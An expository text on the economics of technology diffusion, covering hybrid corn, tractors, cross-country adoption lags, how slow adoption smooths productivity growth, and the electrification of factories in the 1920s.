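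Both accounts can explain this pattern, because a larger gain makes adoption worthwhile for more farms and, as Griliches pointed out, is also easier to notice. Other details of the study help distinguish the accounts. Almost no farmer in Iowa planted a whole crop with hybrid seed at first. Most tried it on a small part of their land, which makes sense if they doubted the seed but not if they were only waiting for it to become cheaper. The ceilings on adoption, however, favour the threshold account. By 1959, hybrids covered nearly all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt, but they had levelled off at 30 to 60% in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, where they were unprofitable on poorer land without irrigation.

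Rural sociologists had explained farmers' decisions by personality, education and social contacts. Griliches agreed that these factors might determine which farmer in a district adopts first, but thought they vary too little between districts to explain why one district adopts faster than another. He conceded that sociological and economic explanations are hard to separate, because poor people tended to live where the corn land was poor.

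David thinks this treatment overstated how alike farmers were. To get the full benefit of hybrid seed, a farmer might also need fertiliser tanks, a new well, better weed control, and enough credit to buy seed again after a failed harvest. Some farmers could therefore know all about hybrids and still be right to refuse them.

David also points out that combining areas stretches the diffusion curve. Suppose two equally large regions each have a slope of 1.0 and so go from 10% to 90% in 4.4 years, but one is ten years ahead of the other. Together they take nearly thirteen years. Someone who saw only the national figures might conclude that farmers were slow to decide, when most of the delay came from the different starting dates.

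### Mansfield's twelve innovations

Mansfield applied the same method to twelve innovations in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railways. According to Stokey's account, it took between 0.9 and 15 years for half the firms to adopt an innovation, with an average of 7.8 years. All twelve innovations eventually reached every firm in the sample, which included only larger firms. These figures measure how quickly firms began to use an innovation. A firm that has adopted one may still use many old machines, so the average machine in the industry changes later.

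Mansfield scored an innovation's profitability by dividing the payback period that firms in the industry usually required by the innovation's own payback period. If firms required four years and the innovation took two, its score was 2. He found that each additional point raised the slope by about 0.53. If an innovation would otherwise take nine years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, one more point cuts that to a little over four. Innovations that required a large investment relative to a firm's assets spread more slowly. The equation fits almost perfectly, although its coefficients depend somewhat on one unusual case, the tin can.

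But a good fit does not establish contagion. David argues that the effect of profitability in Mansfield's data came from the innovations that required expensive equipment, and that Mansfield's measures probably reflected differences in the firms' scale of production. Under the threshold account, large firms would buy such equipment first even if every firm were equally well informed.

Mansfield also tested whether an innovation spreads more slowly when it makes durable equipment obsolete. The estimate had the expected sign but was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against an effect, because a sample of only twelve innovations in four industries could easily be too small to detect one.

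### Tractors without friction

American farmers long seemed to have been needlessly slow to adopt the tractor. Adjusted for inflation, tractors cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, but farmers adopted them much faster in the later period. One threshold study estimated that in the Corn Belt in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but hadn't.

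Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, concluded that farmers had not been slow to adopt tractors. In their model, farmers are fully informed, have nothing to learn, and can rent tractors, horses and land by the year. Each year they choose the cheapest combination of these and labour. Manuelli and Seshadri used actual prices, wages and interest rates, along with estimates of tractor quality, to calculate how many tractors farmers in the model would use between 1910 and 1960. The result was close to the S-shaped curve of actual tractor use.

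Tractors improved over the period, but wages had more effect on when farmers adopted them. Adjusted for inflation, farm wages hardly changed from 1910 to about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so higher wages raised the cost of using horses relative to tractors, just as they can make an old machine worth scrapping.

The model also includes the incentive to wait, although farmers in it never postpone a purchase. If people expect better or cheaper tractors soon, today's tractors will lose resale value quickly. Their owners must charge higher rent to cover the loss, so farmers rent fewer tractors.

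This shows that the slow spread can be explained without ignorance, learning costs or poor access to credit, though these may still have contributed. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some parameters and estimated others from the data, which helps the model to fit. They also took the path of tractor quality as given, so the model leaves out any friction that slowed the improvement of tractors. The assumption that tractors are rented is also strong, though they cite evidence that many farmers hired others to do tractor work.

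Gross, in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, argues instead that early tractors spread quickly only among farmers who needed the few kinds of work they could do. Other farmers could not use tractors until they became more versatile. Under either explanation, tractors were better in the 1940s than in 1910, so counting the whole period as one adoption lag treats decades of later inventions as part of the first one.

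### What seed and tractors reveal about durable equipment

Farmers buy hybrid seed every year, so they don't have to wait for old seed to wear out. Hybrid corn still took 4 to 12 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual acreage in a given area, according to Manuelli and Seshadri's calculation from Griliches's estimates. Deciding, testing and adjusting can therefore take years even when there is no durable stock to replace.

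Equipment has usually taken longer to spread. Manuelli and Seshadri cite one study of 21 innovations that took an average of 15 years, and another of 265 innovations, most of which took between 15 and 30. Steam locomotives took 54 years. Some of these figures are rough. For example, Manuelli and Seshadri's source gives 25 years for diesel locomotives, while Greenwood and Jovanovic report 12.

The durability of equipment is not the only reason for the difference. The adoption times for seed are for single districts, while many of those for equipment are for whole countries, which makes them longer. A farmer can also test a new seed on one field but cannot buy part of a tractor. And tractors became attractive only gradually, as wages rose.

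Horse numbers show more directly that farmers, like the railways that went on buying steam locomotives, were not waiting for their old stock to wear out. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. If farmers had stopped breeding and buying young animals in 1920, hardly any would have been left by 1950. Instead, as Manuelli and Seshadri note, farmers kept investing in horses while the total declined.

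Capital turnover can still lengthen the delay, since a farmer who has just bought a young horse has a reason to keep it even if a tractor becomes the better choice the next spring.

### Lags between countries

The delays are much longer when the adopter is a whole country. According to Stokey, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in 2010 that fifteen technologies took an average of 45 years after their invention to reach a country. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies and 139 countries and found an average of 42 years. A tenth of the lags were 8 years or less, and another tenth were 82 years or more.

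| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Countries with a usable estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanised spindles | 1779 | 130 | 23 |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 | 43 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 30 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 54 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 61 |
| Tractors | 1892 | 57 | 87 |
| Synthetic fibres | 1931 | 29 | 45 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 62 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 42 |

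These lags end when a technology arrives in a country, so they exclude the time it then takes to reach most people there.

Few countries recorded when a technology arrived, so Comin and Mestieri inferred the date from later use. They had yearly figures such as tonnes of steel or numbers of telephones. In their model, use grows quickly just after arrival, because each improved version adds a lot to the few already there, and then grows more slowly. After allowing for the country's income and for general trends, the logarithm of use contains a term that rises in proportion to

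ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*),

where *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the country's lag.

This term rises by about 1/(*t* − *τ* − *D*) a year, so economists can estimate from its growth rate how long a country has had the technology. Suppose the proportion is one to one, and this part of a country's use was growing by 10% a year in 1950. The technology must have arrived about ten years earlier, in 1940. If it was invented in 1900, the lag is 40 years. On a graph, a longer lag moves the whole curve to the right, while less intensive use moves it down.

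The method works only if the data include the early, curved part of the record. Comin and Mestieri kept 65% of their estimates and dropped those that were imprecise or put a technology's arrival well before its invention. They also assumed that a technology's curve has the same shape in every country. When they relaxed this assumption, for 94% of the combinations of country and technology they could not reject a common shape.

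The threshold account gives one reason why poorer countries wait. Stokey points out that inventors in rich countries tend to design labour-saving machines, which cost about the same everywhere. Suppose a machine costs $5,000 a year and replaces one worker. It saves money immediately where the yearly wage is $10,000, but not where it is $2,500. If the lower wage grows by 3% a year and the machine's cost falls by 4% a year, the machine starts to save money there after about ten years, even if firms knew about it from the start.

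Comin and Mestieri also simulated how such lags affect growth. In their simulation, the world's best techniques suddenly began to improve faster in 1765. Growth in Western countries stayed near its old rate until about 1830, and growth elsewhere did not take off until about 1870. The simulation assumes that their 25 technologies are typical of all those invented in the period.

### Whether newer technologies spread faster

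The 25 technologies are unlikely to be typical of inventions in general. Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies with data for many rich and poor countries, and all twelve of Mansfield's innovations reached every firm in the sample. Because of this survivor bias, an invention that failed, or that only a few firms ever used, would not appear in either study. If five inventions spread in ten years and another five never spread, the average for the survivors is ten years, and someone who relies on that average when launching a new invention will be too optimistic.

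Survivor bias matters less when explaining past falls in average cost. Failed inventions contributed nothing to those falls, so only the lags of successful ones are relevant. But recent inventions raise a related problem, because their longest lags have not had time to appear. A study published in 2017 could not have measured a lag of more than 34 years for the internet, and Comin and Mestieri have usable estimates of its lag for fewer than a third of their countries. The countries the internet reached last are the most likely to be missing.

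Newer technologies seem to reach countries sooner after their invention. Comin and Mestieri's fitted trends imply that an invention of 1820 took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 to reach a non-Western one, compared with about 11 and 14 years for an invention of 1980. The decline was uneven. Average lags for the 13 technologies invented between 1835 and 1912 range from 26 to 68 years and fall only slightly over the period. Most of the overall decline comes from the very long lags of spindles, railways, and steam and motor ships, and from the short lags of technologies invented since 1950, which are the most affected by missing late adopters.

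There is less evidence that newer technologies spread faster once they have arrived. Mansfield tested for this trend among his twelve innovations and did not find a statistically significant one. Diesel locomotives replaced steam much faster than steam locomotives had spread, but that is a single comparison, and the railways already had tracks, stations and customers when diesels arrived.

Poorer countries have fallen further behind in how much they use new technologies. The same trends imply that, after allowing for differences in income and in the date of arrival, non-Western countries used an invention of 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western ones, and an invention of 1980 only about 25% as intensively. Stokey suggests that some firms in these countries adopt modern technology late and others never do, and cautions that the measure also reflects differences in what countries produce.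 Mobile phones or computers may now reach a poor country within a few years of reaching a rich one, but still raise its average productivity much less.

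## What slow adoption does to an aggregate series

In the late 1940s, American productivity was still gaining from tractors, diesel locomotives and hybrid corn, all more than a decade old. Growth in any year combines the effects of inventions from many earlier years, which makes it steadier than invention. How much steadier depends on how widely the lag weights spread each effect over time.

### Growth as a weighted sum of past inventions

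Let *a*ₜ stand for the percentage that the inventions of year *t* will eventually add to average productivity, once all their users have adopted them. The lag weights are *w*₀ for the year of invention, *w*₁ for the year after, and so on. Growth in year *t* is then

*g*ₜ = *w*₀*a*ₜ + *w*₁*a*ₜ₋₁ + *w*₂*a*ₜ₋₂ + …,

where the weights add up to one. If inventions eventually add 2% a year on average, growth also averages 2% a year, however long the lags.

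The fluctuations around that average do change. Suppose that *a* has variance *σ*² and that each year's inventions are independent of every other year's. The variances of independent terms add up, and multiplying a term by *w* multiplies its variance by *w*², so

variance of growth = *σ*² × (*w*₀² + *w*₁² + *w*₂² + …).

If the effect arrives evenly over *n* years, each weight is 1/*n* and their squares add up to 1/*n*. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and measures a typical fluctuation, falls to 1/√*n* of its original size. Spreading the effect evenly over two years cuts it to 71%, and over twenty years to 22%.

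For example, let *σ* be 2 percentage points. If everyone adopted at once, growth would lie between 0 and 4% in about two years out of three. If adoption were spread evenly over twenty years, that range would narrow to about 1.6% to 2.4%.

| How the effect arrives | Average delay in years | Standard deviation of growth, as a share of *σ* |
|---|---|---|
| All in the year of invention | 0 | 100% |
| All of it ten years later | 10 | 100% |
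| Evenly over 2 years | 0.5 | 71% |
| Evenly over 20 years | 9.5 | 22% |
| Weights that decline by 10% a year | 9 | 23% |
| The S-shaped curve of the ten chair factories | 2.3 | 45% |
| The replacement echo, with 64 of 100 machines wearing out together | 6 | 65% |

Slow adoption smooths growth by spreading an invention's effect over many years, not by delaying it. If every user adopted exactly ten years after an invention, growth would fluctuate as much as invention does, only ten years later. The replacement echo has more than twice the average delay of the chair factories but smooths growth less, because most of its effect arrives in a single year.

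Each additional year of lag also smooths the series less than the one before. Halving the standard deviation means spreading each invention's effect over four times as many years, so reducing it from 22% to 11% would require inventions to take eighty years, rather than twenty, to have their full effect.

### Next year's growth and the distant level

Lags make growth in the near future easier to forecast, because many of the inventions that will drive it already exist. With weights that decline by 10% a year, the formula for growth reduces to

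*g*ₜ₊₁ = 0.9*g*ₜ + 0.1*a*ₜ₊₁.

Existing inventions account for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance of growth one year ahead, 35% five years ahead and 12% ten years ahead. With these particular weights, a forecaster can use this year's growth rate in place of a list of past inventions, because the rate already sums up their remaining effect.

An invention made next year may add little to next year's growth, but by the end of the century it will have had nearly its whole effect on the level of productivity. The table compares the typical error in a forecast of the level, again with *σ* at 2 points, assuming the forecaster knows every invention up to now and none of the later ones.

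| Years ahead | Share of that year's growth variance due to existing inventions | Error in the level, weights declining by 10% a year | Error in the level, immediate adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 35% | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 12% | 2.8% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 1% | 5.8% | 8.9% |
| 50 | almost none | 12.1% | 14.1% |
| 100 | almost none | 18.6% | 20.0% |

Slow adoption delays the effect of an unexpected invention but doesn't reduce its eventual size, so it lowers forecast error mostly at short horizons. Lags reduce the error by 90% for a forecast one year ahead but by only 7% for a forecast a century ahead. A 100-year forecast with these lags is about as uncertain as an 86-year forecast without them.

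A smooth record can therefore make a forecaster too confident. With these weights, yearly growth has a standard deviation of 0.46 points. A forecaster who knew that figure but treated each year's growth as independent would expect an error of 3.2% after fifty years, about a quarter of the correct value.

### Telling lags from many small inventions

Many small, independent inventions are a rival explanation for smooth growth, and they can reduce its fluctuations as much as slow adoption does. Suppose that one big invention a year gives growth a standard deviation of 2 points. Replacing it with 19 independent inventions, each a nineteenth of the size, cuts the standard deviation to 0.46 points even if everyone adopts them at once. Spreading each big invention's effect over years, with weights that decline by 10% a year, also cuts it to 0.46 points, so the two explanations cannot be distinguished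 by the size of the fluctuations.

The order of the fluctuations can. With lags, the same inventions contribute to growth in neighbouring years, so a fast year tends to follow another fast year. The covariance between growth rates *k* years apart is

*σ*² × (*w*₀*w*ₖ + *w*₁*w*ₖ₊₁ + *w*₂*w*ₖ₊₂ + …),

which is positive whenever inventions add to growth in years that are *k* apart. If everyone adopts at once, two different years have no inventions in common and the covariance is zero, however small or numerous the inventions are.

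Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between a series and its own past values. If the weights decline by 10% a year, the autocorrelation is 0.90 for successive years, 0.59 for years five apart and 0.35 for years ten apart. If the weights are spread evenly over twenty years, it is 0.95, 0.75 and 0.50.

The difference also appears in ten-year averages. When yearly growth has a standard deviation of 0.46 points and the years are independent, good and bad years largely cancel within a decade, so the ten-year average has a standard deviation of only 0.15 points. With the 10% weights, the ten-year figure is 0.39 points. Long lags therefore keep growth similar from one year to the next but let it differ noticeably between decades.

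If lags and small inventions both smooth growth, *σ* is smaller but the correlations are the same, because *σ* cancels out of them. The test therefore measures how much lags smooth any unevenness in inventions, and that unevenness may already be slight. Jovanovic and Lach (1993), in *Diffusion Lags and Aggregate Fluctuations*, used US data on individual products and found that the standard deviation of product quality was 56% of the average. If a product's contribution to growth is proportional to its quality, and 100 independent new products a year produce average growth of 2%, the standard deviation of growth would be only 0.11 points before any lags. Lags can smooth growth much further only if a few inventions outweigh the rest or if inventions come in clusters.

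Clusters of inventions also complicate the test, because if one invention prompts others over the next few years, successive growth rates will be alike even when everyone adopts at once. Measurement error can hide a real lag by making successive growth rates less alike. If a statistician overstates output in one year, measured growth will be too high that year and too low the next.

The test also cannot distinguish diffusion that starts slowly, as on an S-shaped curve, from diffusion that starts quickly, because reversing the order of any set of lag weights leaves every variance and correlation unchanged. If a third of an invention's effect arrives in the first year and two-thirds in the second, the correlation between successive growth rates is 0.4. If two-thirds arrives first and one-third second, the correlation is still 0.4 and the variance is the same. *Diffusion of Technical Change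 and the Identification of the Trend Component*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, makes the related point that standard approximations to diffusion can produce a series whose underlying shocks cannot be worked out from its past.

### Autocorrelation in technology costs

Farmer and Lafond looked for autocorrelation in their cost records for 53 technologies. They let part of each year's shock carry over into the next:

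*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = *μ* + *v*ₜ + *θv*ₜ₋₁,

where *y* and *μ* are again the logarithm of cost and its trend, *v*ₜ is the new shock and *θ* sets the size of the carry-over. This is a lag of the simplest kind. A fraction 1/(1 + *θ*) of a shock's total effect arrives in the first year, and the rest in the second.

Averaging the estimates of *θ* for individual technologies gave 0.25. A second estimate, 0.63, is the value that best reproduced the size of the errors in more than 6,000 forecasts made from past dates. A value of zero clearly does not fit the data, because it implies squared errors only about half as large as the actual ones.

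| | *θ* = 0.25 | *θ* = 0.63 | Even spread over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect in the first year | 80% | 61% | 5% |
| Correlation between successive years | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Standard deviation, relative to immediate arrival | 82% | 73% | 22% |

Even under the higher estimate, almost three-quarters of the variation remains. If lags caused all the autocorrelation in these records, they would still explain only a modest part of the smoothness.

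Some of the autocorrelation probably comes from averaging rather than from lags. Many of the records give the average cost over each year, and Farmer and Lafond point out that averaging can create autocorrelation by itself. If costs changed at random throughout the year, with no lags, successive changes in the yearly averages would still have a correlation of about 0.25, which is enough to account for all of the lower estimate. The higher estimate may also reflect other departures from the model, such as occasional changes in a technology's trend.

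An equation with only one year of carry-over could miss lags that last for decades, but two other results suggest that long lags are unimportant in these data. Forecast errors grew with the forecast horizon about as fast as the simple model predicted, so Farmer and Lafond saw no strong support for "long memory", in which shocks affect later changes for a very long time. Forecasts also improved when they estimated the trend from 16 years of data instead of 4. If lags had made the rate of improvement drift slowly, the most recent years alone would have given better forecasts, at least for the next year or two.

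The yearly changes in cost are fairly uneven. For solar modules, their standard deviation was about 15 points, larger than the average yearly fall. The estimate of *θ* for solar modules alone was 0.05, close to no carry-over, although 34 years of data are too few to estimate it precisely. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also fluctuated more. A technology whose cost falls by 10% a year typically has a standard deviation of about 10 points. The regularity is in the long-run trend, and a steady average rate of invention is enough to keep that trend steady.

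These records mostly cover the cost of new units, not of all units in use, so any lags among users should appear in economy-wide productivity instead.

### The search for lags in US output

National output is poorly suited to the test because recessions and recoveries outweigh the effect of technology. Suppose that slow-spreading inventions give yearly growth a standard deviation of 0.46 points, and that the business cycle adds independent fluctuations with a standard deviation of 2 points. The inventions then account for 5% of the variance in growth. Even if invention-driven growth has a correlation of 0.90 between successive years, it adds less than 0.05 to the correlation in total growth. With seventy years of data, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.12.

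Economists have tried to split output into a trend, which they attribute to technology, and a temporary cycle. For a long time the standard trend was a random walk, in which each shock raises output permanently and has its full effect at once. Lippi and Reichlin (1994) argued that such a trend cannot represent productivity growth, since new techniques take time to spread. Their model, which used an S-shaped diffusion curve in the trend, fit postwar US quarterly data as well as the standard model did and used fewer parameters. Because the two models fit equally well, the data are compatible with slow diffusion but do not rule out immediate adoption.

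In Lippi and Reichlin's model, the cycle had a very low variance compared with the trend. Rotemberg (2002), in *Stochastic Technical Progress, Nearly Smooth Trends and Distinct Business Cycles*, also assumed slow diffusion, but in his model the cycle accounts for nearly all short-run movements. He fitted a very smooth trend to US output from 1947 to 1998, then chose a technology process to match it. In that process, a new shock has almost no effect at first, and output growth peaks about fifteen years later. He also set the typical quarter's shock to change the long-run level of output by 1.1%.

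Both numbers are assumptions of the simulation, so it is not independent evidence that diffusion takes this long. The variance formula implies that his process reduces the standard deviation of quarterly technology growth to about a tenth of that of the shocks, as an even spread over 24 years would. In one version of the model, technical progress typically changes output growth by 0.03 percentage points from one quarter to the next, whereas actual US output growth typically changes by 1.2 points.

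Rotemberg then added an artificial business cycle that resembled the American one and generated 500 histories, each of 205 quarters. He removed a smooth trend from each history, as an economist would with real data. The remainder had a correlation of about 0.94 with the artificial cycle, but its quarterly changes had a correlation of only about 0.05 with the changes due to technical progress. If inventions spread this slowly, deviations of output from a smooth trend contain almost no information about technology.

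The fitted trends were less good at recovering the growth due to technical progress, even though Rotemberg had built the data so that nothing else affected long-run growth. Dating a burst of invention from a smooth trend in actual output data must be harder. The published version, *Stochastic Technical Progress, Smooth Trends, and Nearly Distinct Business Cycles* (Rotemberg 2003), reaches the same main conclusion, that detrended output is largely unrelated to technical progress.

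An invention can affect output before anyone uses it, through expectations. In Rotemberg's 2003 model, people who learn that they will be richer in fifteen years consume more and work less now. Output initially falls by about 2% of the eventual gain in the simplest version, but the fall almost disappears if changing investment quickly is very costly. The paper also finds that permanent shocks initially lower hours and output in statistical models of US data. *Technology Innovation and Diffusion as Sources of Output and Asset Price Fluctuations* (Comin, Gertler and Santacreu, 2009) gives expectations a much larger role and attributes nearly a third of the variation in output over the business cycle to innovation shocks.

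Rotemberg and the economist Edward Prescott disagree because they assume different speeds of diffusion. In Prescott's 1986 model, technology follows nearly a random walk, and technology shocks alone produce fluctuations about as large as the actual ones. Prescott chose the random walk because it resembles measured TFP. Rotemberg objects that measured TFP also moves in the short run for other reasons, such as employees working harder because orders are high.

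*Diffusion of Technical Change and the Identification of the Trend Component* proves that one can divide a series such as output into permanent and temporary parts in infinitely many ways, with a trend of almost any shape. Choosing among these divisions requires evidence beyond the output data on how fast inventions spread.

Jovanovic and Lach used records of individual products to measure diffusion and found that a new product gains only 4.3% of its potential market each year. If the gains come evenly, a product takes about 23 years to reach its whole market. The standard deviation of growth is then only 21% as large as that of invention, and growth rates ten years apart have a correlation of 0.57. Because diffusion was so slow, their model explained only the slow movements in output per person in the G7 countries.

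*Product Innovation and the Business Cycle* (Jovanovic and Lach, 1997), the published version, compares the model's autocovariances with those of US output. The model predicts too little covariance between periods close together, which is unsurprising because it leaves out the short-lived shocks behind ordinary recessions. It also predicts too much covariance between periods far apart, which Jovanovic and Lach call a puzzle. Adding short-lived shocks would not solve it, because they lower correlations by raising the total variance but don't change the covariance between distant years.

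This is the most direct evidence against long lags as a major source of smoothness in output, but the short record weakens it. Statisticians measure covariance around the average of the available years, and slow swings shift that average. With weights that decline by 10% a year and fifty years of data, this lowers the measured covariance by about 30% of the true variance of growth, so a true correlation of 0.35 between growth rates ten years apart would appear close to zero.

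Faster diffusion would reduce the excess covariance in the example. If products spread twice as fast, the ten-year correlation would drop from 0.57 to 0.14. But Jovanovic and Lach found that the speed of diffusion plays only a minor role in shaping the business cycle, while it has very large effects on the level of output. If best practice improves by 2% a year and the average delay is eleven years, productivity is about 20% below what immediate adoption would give. Halving the delay would raise productivity by about 11%.

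### When recessions slow adoption

All these calculations assume fixed lag weights. If firms adopt more slowly in bad times, lags can add fluctuations even when the pace of invention never changes.

Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019), in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, tested whether the speed of diffusion varies with the business cycle. They used records of 26 production technologies, 21 from Britain and 5 from the United States, that spread at various times between 1947 and 2003. For each technology and year, they calculated the ratio of firms that had adopted to firms that had not. On a logistic curve, the logarithm of this ratio rises by the same amount every year. They measured how much the actual rise varied with the cycle, after allowing for the technology's age, since diffusion tends to slow as a technology gets older.

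When output per person was 1% above its trend, the natural logarithm of the ratio of users to non-users rose by an extra 0.036 to 0.041 a year. Suppose 20% of firms use a machine and this logarithm normally rises by 0.5 a year. After one year, the share of users would reach 29% if output were on trend, but only 27% if output were 3% below trend. The effect is modest for one technology in one year, but a recession can slow the adoption of many technologies at once.

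The 2008–09 recession may have had a larger effect. Anzoategui and colleagues tracked the spread of broadband, online buying and online selling among British firms. Their average speed of diffusion was 86% above its mean in 2004 and 74% below it in 2009. Three related technologies in one country are a small sample, and the financial crisis was an unusually severe shock.

A hypothetical economy shows how a temporary slowdown in adoption affects productivity. Inventions add 2% a year to potential productivity, and each year firms adopt a tenth of the backlog of unused improvements. The backlog then stays at 20%, and productivity grows by 2% a year. Then a recession halves the adoption rate for two years.

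| Year | Share of the backlog adopted | Backlog at the start of the year | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 5% | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 5% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 10% | 22.0% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 10% | 21.8% | 2.2% |

By the end of year 2, productivity is almost 2% below its old path. The larger backlog then makes growth slightly faster than before, but productivity takes nearly seven years to recover half the loss. Anyone who assumed immediate adoption would wrongly conclude that invention had slowed for two years.

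Anzoategui and colleagues built a similar backlog into a full model of the US economy. Firms in the model use skilled labour to adopt inventions, and they adopt fewer in a recession because adopting is less profitable. In the model, slower adoption explains much of the fall in productivity, relative to trend, during and after the 2008–09 recession. No national statistics measure adoption directly, so this result depends on the model's assumptions about how firms decide. However, company spending on licences for university inventions follows a similar path to the model's estimate of adoption.

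Productivity had started to fall below trend around 2004 or 2005, before the financial crisis. In the model, that earlier decline comes mainly from less productive research, so slow adoption explains only part of the slowdown. Deep recessions also don't always do lasting damage to productivity. None appeared after the recession of 1981–82, when, as Anzoategui and colleagues note, strong fiscal and monetary policy helped output recover quickly.

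## Factory electrification and automatic telephone switching

The history of a single technology can show what its users were doing during a long lag, which national statistics cannot. Economists' standard example is electric power in factories. According to the History News Network, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s. In the best-known explanation, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David argued that electric motors did little for productivity until firms redesigned their factories around them. The telephone company AT&T is another useful case because it controlled most of the network. It replaced its last local operators with automatic switches in 1978, nearly 90 years after the switch was invented.

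### From shafts to wires

The historian Warren Devine described the electrification of factories in *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). In a typical factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned long overhead shafts, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shafts all turned together, so a repair in one department could stop the others. The building had several storeys to keep the machines near the engine, and strong walls to hold up the shafts.

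At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This could save only a little money, because energy was a small share of production costs. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites Devine's estimate that the share was 0.5 to 3%. Even if electricity had halved the energy bill, total costs would have fallen by 1.5% at most.

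The next step was group drive, in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of related machines. The factory could stop one group while the others kept running. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that group drive remained popular until the 1920s. Owners often just added the motors to their existing equipment.

Under unit drive, each machine had its own motor, so the shafts and belts disappeared and a machine could stand anywhere a wire could reach. Firms could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials no longer travelled back and forth. Damron cites a 1934 estimate by the economist Harry Jerome that moving materials accounted for over 20% of the average factory's wage bill. If a better layout cut that work by a third, the wage bill would fall by about 7%.

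Some firms reorganised without moving. Devine cites the US Government Printing Office, which fitted 40 more presses into the same building after it electrified. But the full benefit often required a new plant, which by Salter's rule was not worth building while the old one was still cheap enough to run.

### The surge of the 1920s

Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, according to figures from David's paper cited in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on his work. David and Wright give the later shares and the growth of total factor productivity in manufacturing.

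| Period | Electric share of factory power | Average yearly rise in the share | TFP growth in manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899–1919 | from under 5% to just over 50% | about 2.3 points | under 1% a year |
| 1919–1929 | from just over 50% to nearly 80% | just under 3 points | over 5% a year |

Factories switched to electricity only slightly faster in the 1920s than before, but total factor productivity (TFP) growth rose more than fivefold. If every switch had raised productivity by the same amount, TFP growth would have risen by only about a quarter. Either firms got much more out of electricity in the 1920s, as David argued, or something else raised productivity too.

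David tested his explanation by comparing how much each industry's TFP growth accelerated from 1909–19 to 1919–29 with how much the capacity of its secondary motors increased. Secondary motors run on electricity that a plant generates itself, and David used them as a rough measure of unit drive. TFP growth tended to accelerate more in industries that added more of these motors. From this relationship, he attributed about half of the roughly five-percentage-point acceleration in annual manufacturing TFP growth to the increase in motors. Damron reports that David's study and a 2019 study by Bakker and colleagues attribute between a quarter and a half of TFP growth in the 1920s to electrification.

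A correlation across industries does not establish that motors caused the acceleration. An industry with strong demand would build new plants, and those plants would have modern motors along with other modern equipment. Comparing industries also cannot detect a cause that affected all of them equally.

David and Wright also report that capital per unit of output rose in all 17 major industry groups between 1899 and 1909, and in 12 of them between 1909 and 1919. In the 1920s it fell in all but two. Unit drive would lower this ratio because it removes heavy shafting, allows lighter buildings and keeps machines working for more of the day. Industries that electrified more also tended to have larger gains in output per unit of capital, and this correlation strengthened during the decade.

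The acceleration was also widespread. TFP growth increased in 13 of 14 major manufacturing groups, and the exception, transport equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. This fits a technology that nearly every industry used, though it would fit a change in the labour market or the business cycle just as well.

David and Wright gave two main reasons for the delay. Replacing a serviceable plant was unprofitable, and electricity was expensive until regional utilities with large power stations cut their inflation-adjusted prices between about 1914 and 1917. The favourable investment climate of the 1920s then led firms to build new plants. Much of electricity's effect, and therefore much of the lag weight, fell in a single decade about forty years after the first power stations. As with the replacement echo, the delay did not smooth productivity growth.

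### Rival causes and other countries

American labour also became much more expensive. More than a million Europeans a year had immigrated in the decade before 1914. The war stopped most of this immigration, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards, and workers changed jobs less often. Machines for moving materials and Henry Ford's assembly methods were also spreading.

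David and Wright found that industries with larger gains in output per worker also tended to have larger gains in output per unit of capital. If higher wages had simply led firms to replace workers with machines, output per worker should have risen most where output per unit of capital rose least. David and Wright concluded that electrification and the new labour market reinforced each other. This makes their effects hard to separate, and David's estimate of one half may include some of the effect of higher wages.

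Britain's experience supports both parts of this account. British manufacturing TFP grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, compared with 0.6% before the First World War, and capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group. Britain built most of its national electricity grid between 1929 and 1933, and its productivity grew faster after 1929 than before. British wages had also jumped, but productivity accelerated much less than in the United States. David and Wright suspect that American firms had more experience with expensive labour and could hire more high-school graduates, who were easier to train for the new factories.

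In *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2002) extended the comparison to Japan and Germany, measuring output per worker.

| Country | Earlier period | Yearly growth | Later period | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1889–1906 | 1.3% | 1906–1929 | 2.2% |
| Britain | 1870–1913 | 1.3% | 1929–1937 | 2.5% |
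| Japan | 1896–1927 | 0.9% | 1927–1938 | 3.1% |
| Germany | 1885–1913 | 2.1% | 1925–1938 | 2.8% |

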